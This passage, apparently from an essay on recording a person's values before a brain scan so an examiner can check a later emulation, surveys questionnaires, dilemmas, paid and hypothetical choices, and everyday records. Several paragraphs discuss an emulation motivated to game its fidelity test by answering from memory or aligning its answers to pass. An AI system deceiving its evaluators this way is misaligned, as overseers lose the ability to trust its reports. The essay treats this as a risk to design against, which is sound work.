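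Dilemmas also leave out most of morality. *Contrasting Two Models of Utilitarian Reasoning* (2023) describes a theory that separates willingness to harm one person for the greater good from impartial concern for everyone's welfare. Trolley problems mainly measure willingness to harm. The famine-relief donor and her emulation might both refuse to push anyone off a bridge, yet the emulation could stop donating. There is no obvious replacement for these dilemmas. In *To kill or not to kill* (2023), Ni, Burns and colleagues reviewed 20 studies of measures of life-and-death decisions and found no gold standard and little work on how the measures relate to one another.

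For a baseline, however, realism matters less than whether answers are steady and differ from person to person, and CNI scores are at least fairly steady. That justifies including dilemmas in the battery, although they don't measure kindness or honesty. If the emulation's answers differed from the person's across many dilemmas, that would be a reason to suspect a fault, but matching answers would reveal little about how the emulation would treat a neighbour. Dilemmas with real consequences could reveal more about that.

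The fame of some dilemmas is a more practical problem than their artificiality. Someone who studied philosophy may have decided years ago what she thinks about the footbridge dilemma, and her emulation could repeat that answer from memory. Choices between kidney patients are harder to memorise, because a computer can generate dozens of new pairs for every session. From 60 such choices, an examiner could estimate how much weight the original gives to each fact about a patient, then check whether the emulation gives similar weights when it judges patients that neither has seen before.

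## Measuring stated values with questionnaires

Games, gambles and dilemmas leave out much of what a person cares about, such as her religion, her independence or the woods behind her house. A questionnaire can cover all these in about ten minutes. Most psychologists who study values rely on a theory by Shalom Schwartz, who defines values as goals that guide people across many situations and that differ in importance.

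### Ten values in a circle

Schwartz's original 1992 theory has ten values in four groups. The table follows the definitions in *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups* (Schwartz and Cieciuch, 2022). The values form a circle, so the last row is next to the first.

| Group | Value | What someone who holds it cares about |
|---|---|---|
| Self-transcendence | Universalism | The welfare of all people and of nature |
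| Self-transcendence | Benevolence | The welfare of people she sees often |
| Conservation | Conformity | Not upsetting others or breaking social rules |
| Conservation | Tradition | The customs of her culture or religion |
| Conservation | Security | Safety and stability |
| Self-enhancement | Power | Control over people and resources |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement | Success by society's standards |
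| Openness to change | Hedonism | Pleasure |
| Openness to change | Stimulation | Excitement and novelty |
| Openness to change | Self-direction | Thinking and choosing for herself |

One action can often serve neighbouring values. For example, a skiing holiday is both pleasant and exciting. Values on opposite sides of the circle conflict, so someone who leaves a steady job to sail round the world gives up security for stimulation.

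Schwartz compares the circle to a colour wheel, on which each shade blends into the next, so researchers can divide it as finely as they like. His later version has 19 values and splits universalism, for example, into tolerance, concern for equality and justice, and care for nature. The finer division could matter for an emulation because an original who loves nature but has little patience with people unlike her would get a middling score for universalism as a whole, and so would an emulation with the opposite attitudes.

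### The Portrait Values Questionnaire

In the Portrait Values Questionnaire, people read short descriptions of people of their own gender and rate how similar each one is to them. *Value priorities and value conflicts in patients with mental disorders* quotes a portrait of someone who likes to be creative and do things in his own way. A man who rates this person as very similar to himself scores high on self-direction.

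The latest version has 57 portraits, three for each of the 19 values. The six answers run from "not like me at all" to "very much like me", and four of them express some degree of similarity, because people tend to think that having values is good. Respondents judge how similar the person in the portrait is to them. Schwartz and Cieciuch explain that asking respondents how similar they are to the person might make them think about their self-image in general instead of the value in question.

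Schwartz and Cieciuch examined answers from 53,472 people in 49 cultural groups. When they pooled the groups, the 19 values fell into exactly the predicted order round the circle. Internal consistency, which measures how well answers to the portraits for one value agree within a sitting, averaged 0.84 for the four broad groups of values, 0.76 for the ten values and 0.70 for the 19. Humility, one of the additions to the original ten, scored only 0.47. In *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found that a Chinese version of the questionnaire measured all 19 values consistently among 9,590 people.

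Low internal consistency matters less when checking an emulation than in most research, because the original and the emulation rate the same three portraits. It is still a reason to look for changes in the ten broader values first, then use the 19 narrower ones to locate any change.

Some people rate nearly everything as important, while others give few high ratings. To remove this difference, researchers centre the scores by subtracting each person's average rating from their scores. If a woman's average is 4.2 and she gives benevolence 5, her centred score for benevolence is 0.8.

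Centring has two side effects. Centred scores always add up to zero, so if an emulation rates power a full point lower than the original did, its centred scores for the other nine values each rise by 0.1, even though it rated them the same. Centring would also hide a general loss of motivation. If everything mattered less to an emulation, it might rate every portrait a point lower, and its centred scores would still match the baseline. The examiner should therefore compare the average ratings too.

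### Rank among others and order within the person

For a baseline, the order of a person's own values matters more than how the person ranks among others on each value. A woman might care more about tradition than 90 per cent of people do but care about benevolence even more, so tradition comes second in her own order. The test-retest correlations in earlier sections concern rank among others.

The order of a person's values is a better check on an emulation than the person's rank in the population, partly because rank depends on who else is alive. Leijen, van Herk and Bardi (2022) found in *Individual and generational value change in an adult population* that Millennials in the Netherlands valued hedonism more than any older generation did. If technicians stored a brain for 40 years, a perfect emulation might rank much lower on hedonism than its original had because the population had changed,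 even though its own order of values would be the same. The order is also closer to what determines choices, since Schwartz's theory holds that people act on trade-offs between values. If the original put independence above security and the emulation did the reverse, the emulation could turn down a job that the original would have taken, even if both of them cared about these two values more than most people.

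Researchers measure how much the order of a person's values has changed by correlating all of the person's value scores at one time with their scores at another. But a high correlation can be misleading, because most people order their values similarly. Nearly everywhere, people put benevolence near the top and power at the bottom. In the next table, the typical scores are medians across Schwartz and Cieciuch's 49 groups, and the other two columns are invented.

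| Value | Typical score | Original | Emulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caring for people close to her | 0.79 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Freedom to choose her own actions | 0.60 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Equality and justice | 0.50 | 1.1 | 0.4 |
| Pleasure | 0.23 | −0.5 | 0.3 |
| Tradition | −0.72 | 0.0 | −0.8 |
| Wealth | −1.33 | −1.7 | −1.4 |

The emulation's scores are almost the same as a typical person's. It has lost the original's unusual concern for justice, her respect for tradition and her indifference to pleasure, but its scores still correlate with hers at 0.78. If the examiner first subtracts the typical score for each value from both sets, the correlation falls to −0.74, and the failure is obvious. The typical scores should come from people of the original's own country and generation. Schwartz and Cieciuch warn that their averages are not norms, partly because people in different cultures may use the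 answer scale differently.

### How steady stated values are

Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues gave the Portrait Values Questionnaire to 270 people, aged 20 to 28, three times at four-year intervals (*Stability and change of basic personal values in early adulthood*, 2016). Leijen and colleagues followed 1,599 Dutch people, aged 16 to 84 at the start, through seven rounds over 12 years. Lake, Bardi and colleagues retested 2,875 Australians, average age about 54, after two years (*A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits*, 2024). *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults*, by Smallenbroek and Stanciu, cites earlier retests over shorter intervals.

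| Source | Interval | Average correlation for a single value |
|---|---|---|
| Retests cited by Smallenbroek and Stanciu | 6 weeks | 0.75 |
| Retests cited by Smallenbroek and Stanciu | 1 to 2 years | 0.56 |
| Lake and colleagues | 2 years | 0.55 |
| Vecchione and colleagues, first interval | 4 years | 0.69 |
| Vecchione and colleagues, second interval | 4 years | 0.77 |
| Leijen and colleagues, one round to the next | 1 to 3 years | 0.53 |
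| Leijen and colleagues, first round to last | 12 years | 0.44 |

The time between tests explains little of the variation in these correlations. People in their twenties, whose values should be the least settled, had the highest correlations even though their tests were four years apart. In the Dutch panel, the correlation was 0.53 after both one year and three years. If real changes in values were the main reason for this low figure, the correlation should have been lower after three years, so random variation in people's answers probably explains most of the shortfall from a perfect correlation. The studies also used different questionnaires, some of which are likely to be noisier than others.

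An examiner needs the short-term retest correlation. If it is 0.75, an examiner who runs one session with the person and one with the emulation can detect a shift in a single value of 1.39 population SDs or more. With four sessions each, the threshold falls to 0.69. Stated values are therefore about as steady as patience and much steadier than choices between gambles.

The order of values within a person was fairly stable over long periods, but not for everyone. For three-quarters of Vecchione and colleagues' participants, the correlation between their two sets of scores was above 0.45 over the first four years and above 0.61 over the next four. Leijen and colleagues found a median correlation of 0.70 over 12 years, with 0.73 in the oldest generation, born before the Second World War, and 0.51 among Millennials. Some people's order almost reversed, with correlations below −0.9, which may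 reflect careless answers as much as real changes in values. The median of 0.70 cannot be fairly compared with the 0.44 for rank among others in the same panel, because the order that most people share raises the first figure but not the second.

Values keep changing in adulthood. Vecchione and colleagues' participants came to care more about conservation, self-transcendence and power, and less about achievement. *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* (Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues, 2023) used two long German panels and found that change continues after youth but more slowly. A 25-year-old's baseline would therefore go out of date sooner than a 60-year-old's. Events such as emigration can also shift values. *The Structure of Value Change* reports that when values shift, those next to each other on the circle tend to change in the same direction, and those opposite each other in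 opposite directions.

A person's most important values are usually the most stable. Lake and colleagues estimated stability at different levels of importance. For tradition, the two-year correlation was 0.90 around the 80th percentile of importance and 0.37 around the 20th. Averaged over all 20 values they measured, it was 0.77 at the 80th percentile, compared with 0.55 for people in general. Benevolence and security were exceptions, perhaps because social pressure makes nearly everyone act on them. If tradition was central to the original person's life and the emulation is lukewarm about it, that is much more suspicious than an equal change in someone who never thought much about tradition.

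Lake and colleagues showed people 21 sets of five values and had them pick the most and least important in each set, rather than rate each value. This method suits a baseline because it forces people to choose between values they might otherwise all rate as "very important". But it can't reveal a general loss of motivation, since someone who cares about nothing still has to make the picks. The portraits and the sets would complement each other.

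### Moral foundations

While Schwartz's questionnaire covers what people want in life, the Moral Foundations Questionnaire covers what they consider right and wrong. It is based on a theory that moral judgments rest on five concerns, called foundations: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. The original version has 30 items, six for each foundation. In the first part, people rate how relevant various considerations are when they decide whether something is wrong, such as whether somebody suffered emotionally. In the second, they agree or disagree with general statements, such as that chastity is an important virtue. Both examples appear in *Moral foundations theory and the narrative self*.

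In *Mapping morality with a compass*, Curry, Jones Chesters and Van Lissa (2019) criticise the Moral Foundations Questionnaire for leaving out family duty, reciprocity, bravery and nearly everything to do with property. Their data also did not support its division into five foundations. They propose a rival questionnaire with seven areas of morality, all based on ways people cooperate. An examiner doesn't have to decide which questionnaire divides morality correctly, because comparing the person's answers with the emulation's item by item will show what has changed even if the five totals combine things that vary separately.

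A 2023 revision dealt with some of the criticism. PsyPost's *Decoding morality across cultures* (2024) describes how the developers started with more than 100 statements, tried them out in several countries, and tested the remaining 50 on 3,902 people from 19 nations before settling on 36. The revision divides fairness into equality and proportionality, which means reward according to contribution. This helps in checking an emulation, because the old questionnaire might give the same fairness score to a person who thought everyone in a firm should earn the same and to their emulation, which thinks the best workers should earn more.

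Estimates of stability vary. Graham and colleagues, who published the original questionnaire in 2011, retested students after about a month and found correlations from 0.68 for fairness to 0.82 for purity. Rehren tested single statements from this questionnaire and from Curry and colleagues' rival one, and the lowest correlation was 0.46. Part of the gap is probably because Graham and colleagues' figures are for totals, which should be steadier than answers to single statements. If the person and the emulation each complete one session, the smallest detectable shift is 1.18 standard deviations at a correlation of 0.82 and 2.04 at 0.46. Because the choice of figure matters so much, whoever records a baseline should measure how much the person's own answers vary between sessions instead of relying on either published estimate.

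### Spring and autumn

Even the time of year may affect the answers. Hohm, O'Shea and Schaller (2024), in *Do moral values change with the seasons?*, analysed 232,975 responses to the Moral Foundations Questionnaire from Americans between 2011 and 2020. In nine of the ten years, support for loyalty, authority and purity peaked in spring and autumn and dipped in summer and winter. Support for care and fairness showed no consistent cycle. Canada and Australia had similar cycles, but in Britain support for loyalty, authority and purity dipped only in summer.

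The effect on any one person is small. Hohm and colleagues report a standardised coefficient of 0.08 for individuals, equivalent to a difference of about 0.2 SDs between the lowest and highest points of the year. This hardly matters when comparing two single sessions. But with ten sessions on each side and a correlation of 0.70, the threshold falls to about 0.48 SDs. If the baseline were recorded entirely in March and the emulation took its tests in June, the seasonal difference would be nearly half that threshold.

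Different people answered at different times of year, so the study can't show that individuals change. The people who answered in June may have differed from those who answered in March. That explanation is less likely because Hohm and colleagues found the same cycle in another year of data after adjusting for age, gender, income, religiosity and politics.

Anxiety, the suggested cause of the seasonal cycle, may matter more for a baseline than the season does. It rises and falls on a similar schedule and statistically explained part of the cycle. Someone waiting for a destructive brain scan may well be anxious at any time of year. If anxiety makes people value loyalty and authority more, the original's last sessions could overstate how much she cares about them, and a calmer emulation would seem to care less than she did. The examiner should therefore record anxiety in every session.

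### When a self-description outlives the motive

Questionnaires are cheap, cover nearly everything people care about, and give steadier results than most behavioural tasks. The answers are also somewhat related to behaviour. Lake and colleagues cite earlier work in which the importance people placed on tradition correlated with an index of related behaviour a year later, at 0.63 among those who valued tradition most and 0.22 among those who valued it least.

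Lake and colleagues defend self-reports because people have the best access to their own thoughts and feelings. This is reasonable for living people, whose self-image has developed alongside their motives. A woman who believes she is generous can check that belief against decades of her own behaviour. An emulation would get both its motives and its self-image from the scan. If only the self-image were copied accurately, the emulation could describe the original person's motives correctly but no longer share them.

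The emulation could answer honestly and still be wrong. Asked how much it resembles a person who thinks it important to help friends, it might remember sitting with a sick friend in hospital every evening for a month and answer "very much like me", even if it no longer wants to visit anyone. On its first day, it would have no evidence except such memories. Like self-ratings of risk-taking, answers drawn from memory can stay the same while motives change.

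The emulation will also want its answers to match the baseline if its legal standing or its family's acceptance depends on being judged faithful. It can easily see what each portrait is about, and agreeing with a statement about generosity doesn't require it to give anything up.

If only its motives had changed, an emulation would probably still describe itself as the person did before the scan, so matching questionnaire answers are weak evidence that its motives are intact. A mismatch soon after the emulation starts is more informative, but it more likely reflects damaged memory or self-knowledge than a change of motive alone. Having no body could also change some answers, especially about pleasure and safety.

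Repeating the questionnaires might solve part of the problem, because the emulation accumulates evidence about itself as it runs. If it keeps failing to call a friend in hospital, it may eventually notice, or friends and family may notice first. Lake and colleagues suggest that acting on a value strengthens it, so a value that the emulation never acts on might also fade from its self-description. If its answers first matched the baseline and then moved steadily towards the values its choices already showed, that would suggest that the motive had changed before the description did. Nobody knows how long this would take.

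The examiner could also have the emulation fill in each questionnaire twice, first with its own answers and then with those it thinks the original would have given. The second set tests its memory of the original. A difference between the two sets would mean that the emulation had noticed a change in itself. Nobody has tried this, and an emulation determined to pass could make the two sets agree.

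Questionnaires can be more useful before the scan, when examiners can use them to decide which choices to record. If the person ranks nature highest among her values and wealth lowest, the tests should include decisions in which protecting a forest costs her money. Examiners can then give the emulation the same decisions instead of relying on its own account of how much it cares about the forest.

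## Choosing between real and hypothetical stakes

In a hypothetical choice, a person only reports what she would do. A woman who ranks nature above wealth, for example, can say she would give $500 to protect a forest without paying anything. In an incentivised choice, the examiner may actually carry out what she chooses.

Paying for every choice would be expensive and would let one choice affect the next, since someone who has just won $100 may gamble more freely. Researchers therefore usually have people make all their choices, then draw one at random and pay only for that one. Nobody knows in advance which choice will count, so it makes sense to treat each as if it were the only one. Bokern, Linde and colleagues (2023), in *The Convergent and External Validity of Risk Preference Elicitation Methods*, went further and paid only one in five of their 4,282 Dutch participants. Those paid received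 €77 on average, which came to about €15 per participant across the whole sample. An examiner with a single original could also save money by paying out after only one session in five, chosen at random.

### Cheap talk and small change

Economists favour paying people according to their choices, because otherwise a person can claim to be generous, or answer without thinking, and lose nothing. Psychologists rely more on hypothetical choices. Kahneman and Tversky, whom *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* quotes, defended them in 1979 by assuming that people can often predict their own choices and have no particular motive to hide what they want. An emulation that needs to be judged faithful does have a motive to hide what it wants.

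However, payment may not make people think much harder. Suppose someone makes 20 choices like the one between $40 now and $55 in 62 days, and one of them, picked at random, will be paid out. A careless answer then costs at most $15 × 1/20, or 75 cents, on average. Careful answers to hypothetical choices could well be less noisy than hasty answers to choices with so little money at stake.

In *Risk Preference*, Mata, Frey and colleagues (2018) reviewed the evidence on risk-taking and largely agreed with the psychologists. Choices between lotteries had a test-retest correlation of about 0.2 over five years, compared with about 0.5 for self-ratings. In the few studies of real-world outcomes, behavioural tasks did no better than self-ratings. Bokern and colleagues later compared both kinds of measure with seven everyday behaviours, most of them taken from official records of savings, investments,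 debt and self-employment. Every self-rating was related to at least six of the seven, while no paid task was related to more than three. People who rated themselves one standard deviation more willing to take financial risks were 11 percentage points more likely to own investments.

These results don't isolate the effect of payment, because a self-rating differs from a lottery task in much more than the money. They also apply poorly to an emulation. A person who owns shares may call herself a risk-taker partly because she owns them, and her emulation would remember owning them whether or not it would buy any more. To measure the effect of payment, researchers have to give people the same task with and without it.

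### Patience and gambles

Payment seems to make very little difference to measures of patience. Brañas-Garza, Jorrat and colleagues (2020), in a draft of *Paid and hypothetical time preferences are the same*, list earlier laboratory comparisons. Nearly all found no significant difference, but their samples were small, with between six and 60 people. The final version (2022) covers 2,043 people in Spain, Nigeria and the UK, randomly assigned to groups in which everyone, one person in ten or nobody received real money. Each person made 20 choices between a sooner and a later sum. On all four measures of patience, the results ruled out an effect of payment larger than 0.18 standard deviations. The draft had concluded that paying one person in ten changed the answers, but that result did not hold in the larger study.

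An effect of 0.18 SDs is much smaller than the shift of about 1.6 SDs that one session on each side can detect. Even if the averages are equal, some individuals could answer differently when money is involved. But Brañas-Garza and colleagues cite a study of 409 German students in which hypothetical and paid measures of patience were highly correlated.

Real payment also creates problems when measuring patience. People who doubt that the experimenter will pay them in three months take the money now, however patient they are. People with savings can choose by comparing the interest on offer with what their bank pays, rather than by their own patience. Someone preparing for a destructive scan has a stronger reason to take the money now, because she may not be alive to collect the later sum. If the choice is hypothetical, the experimenter can ask her to assume she will be alive to spend it.

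The evidence on gambles is less consistent. In a 2002 experiment, which *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* summarises, Holt and Laury found that raising the stakes of a set of gambles made people more cautious when the money was real, but not when it was imaginary. Hackethal, Kirchler and colleagues (2023) gave four standard risk tasks to private investors, professional investors and students, and found no significant difference between paid and unpaid choices.

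The two findings may be compatible, since people have little reason to treat real money differently from imaginary money until the sums are large. If so, hypothetical gambles are adequate for modest sums, but a woman who says she would stake $20,000 on a coin toss might not do it with real money. Brañas-Garza and colleagues also mention two studies in which people took more risks when only some participants would receive money. An examiner who pays out after one session in five should therefore give the emulation the same odds of being paid.

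### Giving money away

Hypothetical stakes are most doubtful for measuring generosity, because people can look kind without giving up any money. Brañas-Garza and colleagues warn against extending their results on patience to social preferences, where they think the evidence that real money matters is quite clear. Even very small sums may matter. *Paying 1 or nothing in dictator games: Unexpected differences* (2024) randomly assigned 1,195 people to split £1 with a stranger for real, for a one-in-ten chance of payment, or hypothetically.

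Payment may also make answers less repeatable. De Matos Fernandes and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Reyna and colleagues, who gave students the social value orientation slider twice, a week apart. The test-retest correlation was 0.75 among 155 students whose choices had no effect on their pay, but only 0.35 among 62 students who were paid according to their choices. If the person and the emulation each completed one session, the smallest detectable shift would be 1.39 population standard deviations for the unpaid version and 2.23 for the paid one.

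Sixty-two people is a small sample, so the true correlation for the paid version could plausibly be anywhere from 0.11 to 0.55, but chance alone is unlikely to explain a gap this wide. The unpaid students may have described the kind of person they would like to be, which changes little in a week, while the paid students may have reacted to what had happened the first time. The German students who took more from strangers in each round of the dictator game also fit this explanation. But this is only one study, and it isn't enough reason to abandon paid choices until someone has repeated it with more people.

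### The mice and the electric shock

Researchers can't stage a trolley dilemma with real human victims, so *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys* (Bostyn et al., 2018) used mice. Students first read ten hypothetical dilemmas and rated how appropriate it was to sacrifice one person for several others. One to two weeks later, each student was shown an electroshock machine in a laboratory, wired to one cage with five mice and another with a single mouse. The experimenter explained that the five mice would receive a very painful but non-lethal shock in 20 seconds unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse. No mouse received a shock, but the students learned this only afterwards.

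Of the 192 students who faced the real cages, 16 per cent left the button alone. Among 83 others who only read about the situation, 34 per cent said they would leave it alone. The earlier ratings predicted what students said they would do to imaginary mice (an odds ratio of 2.14, where 1 would mean no relationship). They did not reliably predict what students did with the real cages, where the odds ratio of 1.35 was too close to 1 to distinguish from chance. The ratings did predict how the students felt, as those who had favoured sacrifice in the dilemmas had fewer doubts and were less uncomfortable.

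Some students suspected a trick. On average they put the chance that no shock would come at 55 per cent, although only 12 were certain of it and the results were similar without them. More seriously, critics found that the two odds ratios do not differ significantly from each other. Bostyn and Roets (2019) accept this in their reply and add that the study was far too small to test the difference. So the experiment shows that people act differently when the victims seem real, but not that hypothetical answers are useless for predicting what each person will do.

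Later experiments found that hypothetical answers had some predictive value. In *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*, Bostyn and a larger team had 794 people decide whether a painful shock would go to two volunteers or to a third volunteer instead. This time the shocks were real. Answers to hypothetical dilemmas moderately predicted the choices, though Bostyn, in *What a real-life 'trolley problem' reveals about morality*, calls the connection "very modest".

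In *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas*, Dickinson (2026) replaced the people on the tracks in trolley problems with bags of money, each representing another participant's $1 bonus. The 301 players had answered ordinary trolley problems four to five years earlier. Those who had minimised deaths in every problem were 13 percentage points more likely to minimise lost bonuses every time. Dickinson suggests the link may come from a habit of careful thinking rather than from moral character. If that is right, an error in an emulation's thinking could change its answers to both kinds of dilemma.

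The shock experiment also shows why a real dilemma is hard to repeat. Everyone faced the choice twice, and about a third switched, mostly to spread the pain more fairly. The first decision did not predict the second. An emulation that remembered sending a shock to one volunteer before the scan might spare that person for the same reason, and the examiner would record a reversal even though the emulation's values had not changed.

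### Two demands on a baseline

A baseline should predict what the original person would really do, and the examiner must be able to repeat it in the same form after the scan. Real stakes predict behavior better when a choice involves giving or harming, but hypothetical stakes are easier to repeat. An emulation may have no use for cash, so a real choice between $20 for itself and $20 for a stranger would no longer be the choice the original faced. With a hypothetical choice, the examiner can reuse the same wording, including an instruction to assume an ordinary household with ordinary bills.

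That instruction encourages the emulation to work out what it used to want. Hypothetical choices therefore have the same weakness as questionnaires, because an emulation could answer both from memory.

### Payoffs that mean the same to both

Some payoffs keep most of their value when the chooser has no body. If the original cares about famine relief, a $50 donation feeds the same people whether she or her emulation directs it, and a payment to her brother is just as useful to him. Before the scan, she could put money into a fund that pays out on randomly drawn choices made by her and her emulation. The fund should allow for inflation in case her brain spends decades in storage.

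*Scaling Charitable Incentives* (2025) reports a field experiment that used donations as rewards, along with people's predictions of how the results would compare with those of cash rewards. In a value battery, though, donations change what a task measures. Someone's choice between $40 for a charity now and $55 for it in two months depends on how urgently she thinks the charity needs money, not on her own impatience. Someone gambling with a donation may likewise be cautious on other people's behalf.

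Donations work best when the chooser has to trade one beneficiary against another, such as dividing $50 between famine relief and her brother. Her choice shows her priorities but not how selfish she is, because she can't keep any of the money. To measure selfishness, the examiner could let her earn donations by doing dull work, such as copying out strings of letters, and record when she stops. The donations must be real, because in *Real incentives really matter*, Drobner, Goerg and Kopsacheilis (2026) found that hypothetical rewards produced only a little extra effort, far less than real ones did. An emulation might find the work more or less tiring than the original did, so a small difference in stopping time would be weak evidence of a difference in selfishness.

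Moral dilemmas can use donations too. In *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems*, Colman, Gold and Pulford point out that they had run trolley experiments with real consequences before anyone used mice. In one, participants' decisions affected how donated meals were distributed among children. Bostyn objects that taking away a meal the experiment provided is not the same as inflicting pain, and that the children were on another continent. The experiment does fall short as a test of how people behave face to face with a victim, but the distance is an advantage for a baseline, because an emulation could make the same decision through a screen and nobody would get hurt.

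### A mix of real and hypothetical choices

No published battery combines the two kinds of stakes for this purpose. The following division seems reasonable:

| Measure | Stakes | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Choices between sooner and later sums | Hypothetical | Payment hardly changes the answers, and the original may not live to collect |
| Choices between a gamble and a sure sum | Hypothetical | Payment makes little difference at modest sums |
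| Social value orientation slider | Hypothetical | Probably steadier unpaid |
| Dividing money between a charity and a relative | Real | Imaginary gifts are free |
| Dull work that earns donations | Real | Imaginary rewards produce little effort |
| Sacrificial dilemmas | Hypothetical, plus a few about donated meals | Real choices may differ from stated ones |

Most of the battery would be hypothetical, which would keep it cheap and easy to repeat. Real choices would take perhaps a quarter of each session. They are included to catch an emulation that gives the right answers but does not act on them, which hypothetical questions alone would probably miss.

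The person and the emulation should do the tasks in the same order. In an online experiment with 637 people, Brañas-Garza and colleagues found that playing other games first made people more patient, whether or not those games involved money.

It would also help to ask about some divisions of money twice, first hypothetically and then, in a later session, with real money. People don't always do what they say they would, and asking twice records the size of the gap. Suppose the famine-relief donor says she would send $40 of the $50 to the charity and the rest to her brother, but sends the charity $30 when the money is real. A faithful emulation should show a similar gap. If it also says $40 but repeatedly sends the charity only $5, the examiner should suspect a motivational error, unless the brother now needs the money more.

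## Adding records from everyday life

When the famine-relief donor divides $50 between a charity and her brother, the examiner has chosen the sum, the recipients and the moment. The tasks record how she responds when asked, but not what she does unprompted, such as setting up a monthly donation years ago or ringing her brother every Sunday. They also miss most of her commitments to particular people, causes and projects. No game with a stranger can show whether she would cross the country for a sick friend or spend ten years restoring a boat. An emulation could give all the right answers in the tasks and still never do such things unprompted. Records of ordinary life can fill part of this gap.

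### How well laboratory choices predict everyday conduct

Records from everyday life can add information because games poorly predict how people behave elsewhere. *On the External Validity of Social-Preference Games* (Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez, 2015) reports the most direct test, in which 363 people came to a laboratory in London on three days of one week. On the first day, they reported how often they had done 20 kinds of good deed, such as carrying a stranger's belongings. On the second, they played seven dictator, ultimatum, trust and public goods games. On the third, they did an unrelated task and collected £30 in notes and coins. As they left, a research assistant asked each of them for one favour, which was to carry some boxes, lend a phone, or give money to a children's charity, an environmental charity or the laboratory. Of those asked for each favour, 88 per cent carried the boxes,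 70 per cent lent the phone and 33 per cent gave to the environmental charity.

Only one of the 48 correlations between game decisions and favours was statistically significant, fewer than the two or three that chance alone would produce. The correlations with past good deeds were no higher than 0.2. But each person faced only one request, so most comparisons included 73 people or fewer. With 50 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.28 to be significant, so the experiment could easily have missed a weak correlation. The published version, *On the external validity of social preference games* (Galizzi and Navarro-Martínez, 2019), also pooled earlier studies. The average correlation between games and conduct outside the laboratory was 0.14, and about 40 per cent of the correlations were significant.

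Patience predicts everyday behaviour little better. In *How Well Do Laboratory-Derived Estimates of Time Preference Predict Real-World Behaviors?*, Bartels, Li and Bharti (2023) questioned 1,308 Americans twice, four and a half months apart, about 36 behaviours ranging from flossing to saving for retirement. Patience was related to about half of them, mostly weakly. Bartels and colleagues also asked 55 researchers to guess the correlations. The guesses averaged only 0.11 but still tended to be too high.

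A real but weak correlation can be useless for predicting what one person will do. *Individual laboratory-measured discount rates predict field behavior* (2008) reports that, among 555 people, discount rates never correlated above 0.28 with any single behaviour, such as smoking or exercise. With a correlation of 0.28, knowing someone's discount rate reduces the typical error in a guess about her behaviour by about 4 per cent. In *Time-Preference Tests Fail to Predict Behavior Related to Self-control*, Arfer and Luhmann (2017) tested predictions on people whose data they had not used to build the model. Scores on their patience tests were reasonably stable over a month but barely improved the predictions.

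In the 2008 study, the correlations for pooled behaviours ranged from 0.09 to 0.38. Chance affects a total less than a single act, so an examiner should rely more on totals, such as a year of donations, than on any one gift.

Results for risk-taking are mixed. Charness, Garcia and colleagues, in *Do Measures of Risk Attitude in the Laboratory Predict Behavior Under Risk*, found that laboratory measures were related to financial decisions in the laboratory but not to risks people took outside it. Standard gambles may also miss the risk preferences that matter most. Schneider and Sutter (2026), in *Risk Preferences and Field Behavior*, tested 658 young people in German schools. Their health-related behaviour, which included smoking, drinking and obsessive smartphone use, was strongly related to prudence but not to ordinary risk aversion. Prudence here means preferring to face an unavoidable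 risk when one is well off rather than badly off. Adding a few questions about it to the battery would take little time.

Measures seem to predict behaviour better when they resemble it. Nichols, Matt-Navarro and colleagues (2026), in *Do risk, time, and social preferences predict sustainable behavior?*, combined 299 results from 39 papers. Overall, preferences were significantly related to environmental behaviour only when researchers measured them in the field. Preferences did predict donations to environmental causes.

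Even if an emulation matches its original in the dictator game, that is weak evidence that it will treat her brother as she did.

### What each kind of record can show

| Record | What it can show | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Bank and card statements | What she gives up money for | Income, prices, a partner's choices |
| Donations | Which causes she supports, and how steadily | Tax rules, who happened to ask |
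| Calendar and phone location | Who and what gets her free time | Working hours, illness, distance |
| Messages | Whom she contacts first, helps or argues with | The other person's habits, calls that left no text |
| Diaries | What she worries about and plans | Her mood when she writes |
| Votes, which she must note down herself | Political and moral priorities | The candidates on offer |
| Decisions at work | Fairness, caution and loyalty when something is at stake | The employer's rules |

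Records of everyday life reflect a person's opportunities as well as her wants. A nurse on night shifts who never volunteers may care as much about her town as a retired neighbour who volunteers every week. The person being scanned should therefore record what she was able to do as well as what she did, by noting her income, her free hours and the requests she refused. Refusals rarely leave a record, so she might keep a list of them for a month or two.

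The emulation will have different opportunities from the original, so directly comparing their spending or time use will be nearly meaningless at first. An examiner could instead give the emulation a phone line, a small budget and free time, and count the conversations and activities it starts. For example, the original might have started two-thirds of the conversations with her brother, while the emulation answers him warmly but never contacts him first in three months. A questionnaire would not have shown that difference, but it might not reflect a change in values, because the emulation might be holding back out of uncertainty about how he feels about it.

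Messages are the largest record many people have. For an experiment on impersonation, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *Who are you?*, assembled 434,085 messages that the lead author had sent or received on six services between 2013 and 2024. It is uncertain how much such an archive reveals about values, because the recent evidence comes from AI imitations of one or two people and mostly concerns how they talk. Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Individual Turing Test*, used about ten years of a volunteer's messages for an AI imitation. Letting the software look up old messages helped most with questions about opinions and preferences, so the archive did contain some evidence of them. Adding older messages brought the software's wording closer to the volunteer's real replies only until the archive covered about eight years, but capturing values may require a longer or shorter archive.

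Wellyanto and colleagues' program copied the lead author's emojis and greetings so much that friends noticed it was overusing them. But when one friend called it incompetent, it didn't object, and the friend said the real man "would've pushed back". Its instructions to stay on topic may explain this. Still, a program that scores kindness from a person's vocabulary would be a poor basis for a baseline. Searching the archive for decisions the person made is safer.

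### Turning past decisions into test items

Suppose the original works for a housing charity and has decided several hundred requests for small hardship grants. An assistant takes 60 of the files and removes from each the original's decision and anything she didn't know when she made it. The emulation reads the edited files and decides each request, and the examiner counts how often its decisions match hers.

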